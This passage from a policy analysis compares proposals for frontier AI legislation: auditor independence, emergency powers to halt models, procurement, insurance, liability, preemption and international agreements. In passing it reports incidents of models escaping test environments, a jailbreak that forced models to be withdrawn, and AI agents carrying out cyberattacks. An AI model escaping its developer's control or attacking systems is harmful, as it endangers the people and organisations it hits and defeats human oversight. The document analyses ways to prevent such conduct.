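- **Duties for developers:** independent verification of safety claims, safety assessments before deployment, reporting of incidents and near misses, and protection for whistleblowers.
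- **Powers and decisions for government:** definitions of unacceptable harm, access to models, and the power to halt unsafe development or deployment.
- **Other protections:** controls on training and internal use, safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and arrangements for liability and redress.

The four duties for developers match priority measures from the 2024 expert survey. But a law that contained only those duties would leave the other six gaps open, and a regulator without access to models or the power to halt them would struggle to enforce them. Legislators who start from a shortlist therefore also need to add the powers to enforce it.

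### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's advisers want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the plan, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings.

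ARI would begin with government examiners alone, because it thinks there is no healthy market for private auditors yet. Once enough accredited firms exist in an area of risk, each developer would choose one, and the government would examine the developer too. Eventually two firms would examine each developer. The government would assign one of the firms and still do some examinations itself. Two examiners make leniency easier to spot, because a firm that keeps missing faults the other examiner finds will stand out.

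The case for government examiners is stronger while there are few developers. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier companies, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a private industry that has to start from scratch. Accredited firms would be more useful later, if there were too many companies and models for the government's staff to assess.

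### Who can halt a model, and how quickly

The proposals differ most on the power to halt a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could do so only after persuading a federal judge in Washington that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model.

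In California, officials could issue an order before a judge reviewed it. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime.

ARI also lets officials act first, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would then have to provide substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This puts more of the burden on the government than California's plan does, in which an order stands unless the developer challenges it or the danger passes.

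Acting first makes sense when AI agents can do a lot of damage in a few hours, but a mistake would be expensive. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, shutting down everything it sells for 72 hours would cost about $550 million in sales, though an order against a single model would cost less. ARI's short time limit is valuable because it keeps a mistaken order from lasting for weeks.

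Requiring a regulator to test models does much less if it cannot block their release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a federal agency to evaluate models before release. Khan finds that the agency could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Understaffing the agency would therefore weaken the rule even if it were never repealed.

Clear procedures would also protect developers. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of a jailbreak by researchers at Amazon. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that the negotiations to restore the models had no rules, protocol or playbook. Hassabis's plan would provide a published test, but an administration could still bypass it because the plan would leave the export-control powers in place.

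### None of the six compares effects and costs

None of the six proposals seems to be based on a comparison of the measured effects and costs of different measures. California's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, and the Commons committee relied heavily on its hearings. Both are evidence of a danger, but neither shows how much any one measure would reduce it.

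Hassabis's proposal comes closest to using evidence of effectiveness, because it would make testing compulsory only after the method had proved "effective and robust". Someone would have to define those words, for example by setting the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests must find.

Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would consider what developers have shown to be feasible. If one company demonstrated a stronger measure, the regulator could require more of all developers in the next cycle, which would help good practices spread. But a developer might avoid trying an expensive measure for fear of having to keep it. Another might try one in order to impose the cost on its competitors.

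Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, to give people time to study the model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, considers this too short, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Legislators cannot tell who is right without an estimate of how much risk another month would remove.

### Procurement, insurance and negligence

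**Procurement** lets a government make a shortlist a condition of its contracts. In California, an order from 30 March covers how the state buys and adopts AI, according to a later order from May 2026 (Governor of California, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint would tie federal contracts to safety requirements, although Khan notes that some of the necessary test methods do not exist yet.

A contract can be easier to enforce than a voluntary promise. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A company that falsely certified its safety measures to win a contract could be sued under the Act. But a developer can refuse to sell to the government, so contract terms have little effect on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

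**Insurance** could work in a similar way, because an insurer can charge more or refuse cover if a developer lacks certain measures. US law already requires each nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of liability insurance. But AI insurers would have few past disasters to base their prices on, and they would care only about the losses they have to pay.

Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as break-ins by AI agents, than to catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covers the first $500 million of a $100 billion disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. A measure that halves the chance saves society $500 million a year on average, but it saves the insurer only $2.5 million. If the measure costs $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

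**Negligence law** lets people sue a company whose failure to take reasonable care harmed them. Common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but US courts can find it insufficient. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

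Under the test of reasonable care that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Strictly, the cost should be compared with the reduction in expected harm, since few precautions remove a risk completely. A shortlist with figures for each measure's cost and effect would give a court much of what it needs to make this comparison.

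Without a shortlist, a court might have to rely on common practice, which is a low standard for frontier AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies mostly plan for fixed categories of risk and have no process for detecting new ones.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. Lawsuits can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw, but they usually come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep liability and add regulation. Amodei would also let courts hold a developer liable even if it had complied with AI legislation, which would give companies a reason to do more than the list requires.

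### Keeping the list current

Many bills treat AI as a static technology, according to an article in Lawfare, so their definitions may not cover later models. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting lasting duties in the statute and letting a regulator set the details. For instance, the statute could require developers to protect their models against theft, and the regulator could set the level of protection and the deadline.

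Reviews would have to be frequent. At the rate of progress that the United Nations panel cited, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks about three to eight times as long as today's within a year. ARI would have the regulator review the standards on a fixed cycle, along with the computing threshold that decides which developers the law covers. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, so the regular reviews matter much more than the expiry date.

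Changing a binding rule takes time in the US because an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its decision. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore need to state plainly that the regulator may change tests and thresholds. An emergency power can cover dangers that arise between reviews. California's plan adds a useful step after each shutdown, when the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance.

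A regulator should also be able to remove measures that don't work. ARI's standards may never fall below the level of safety already reached, although the regulator could relax a technical requirement if the public stayed equally safe. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments, as several have done. But nobody can yet measure overall safety accurately, so a regulator might keep a useless test because it could not prove that dropping it was safe.

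### Developers' influence on the list

Developers have written several of the texts that Congress is considering, and they know far more about their models than officials do. A body that can revise its own standards gives developers a permanent opportunity to influence it, as Khan warns. Developers would also fund Hassabis's standards body, although independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board.

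Authorities' power to order halts depends on how a law is drafted, and Anthropic's two proposals differ on this. Amodei's outline would let authorities halt training and internal use as well as release, while the company's draft bill limits halts to the narrow cases described above. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson who calls the bill's contents "sensible policies". Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but he told readers on social media to judge Anthropic by its actions, because this weaker bill was the only federal one it had supported.

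Keeping developers out altogether would probably produce unworkable rules. ARI would let them contribute evidence while the regulator alone decides. The public comment process also helps, because outsiders can see who asked for a change and whether the regulator gave a good reason for it. A short list makes this scrutiny easier, since a journalist or a small non-profit can follow changes to eight measures but not to several hundred.

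Established companies could also use their influence to keep competitors out. Khan describes audits and tests before release as a tollbooth for a start-up about to join the frontier companies. ARI would limit its rules to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For a company of that size, an outside review would be a minor expense at the rough prices estimated earlier.

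### Could a modest list displace stronger limits?

A weak federal law can directly displace a stronger state law through preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 document behind the bill, says preemption should be "surgical" and leave subjects such as child safety to the states.

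Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws years before the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them exist. Legislators can avoid this by making the federal list a minimum that states are free to exceed. ARI would do this, and Amodei now wants the same in most areas. If Congress insists on preemption, it could delay it until the federal system is running.

A modest list could also reduce the political pressure for stronger limits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Opponents of the Act could argue that a short list counts as those regulations and that a pause is no longer necessary. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes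 a British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a series of private members' attempts to control AI.

People who want a ban also have limited time, and working on a modest law leaves them less of it for a strong one. This matters less if a legislature is already considering the modest bill and they only have to endorse it. Modest rules can also make stronger ones easier to introduce later. A government has to know who is training powerful models before it can limit them, and published tests, incident reports and whistleblowers may alert the public to a danger.

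There is no good evidence on which effect is larger. Psychologists have tested the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. How individuals respond to requests is also a poor guide to what a legislature will do.

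Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more specific objection to Amodei's plan. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection is serious for a law under which officials clear models for release, but it applies much less to incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which do not certify that any model is safe.

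Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Whether a modest list does harm therefore depends a good deal on how realistic a ban is. The Trump administration has rejected even milder oversight, so a federal ban looks unlikely for now.

California is more likely to act soon. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state's proposals also show that one law can contain both a list of basic duties and a strong limit. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, one recommendation would let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. Wiblin supports the plan but thinks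 companies may challenge it in court.

### Developers in other countries

A country's law can reach foreign developers that want to sell there. Hassabis would eventually apply his test to every frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it came from. But a foreign developer can publish a model's weights online without selling anything. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit their models.

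International agreement would help, and there is some support for it. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration on frontier AI that 20 countries and the EU had joined by the next day. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the declaration calls for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared methods for reporting serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

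These measures are close to what the national proposals have in common, which would make it easier for countries to adopt compatible rules. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not join the declaration. It is also a call for action, so it does not oblige developers to act. It could still influence American companies if enough signatories made the same tests a condition of entering their markets.

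The United States, China and dozens of other countries signed a statement on safe and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that the statement contains no binding commitments, which probably made it easier to sign. According to Amodei, the White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

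Britain, which was not on the September list of signatories, wants the G20 countries, including the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. UK AISI should publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so an early agreement may have to focus on technical matters such as a common format for incident reports. Penalties would be harder to agree but may matter more. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that international standards on banking and money laundering worked because countries and companies that ignored them faced real consequences.
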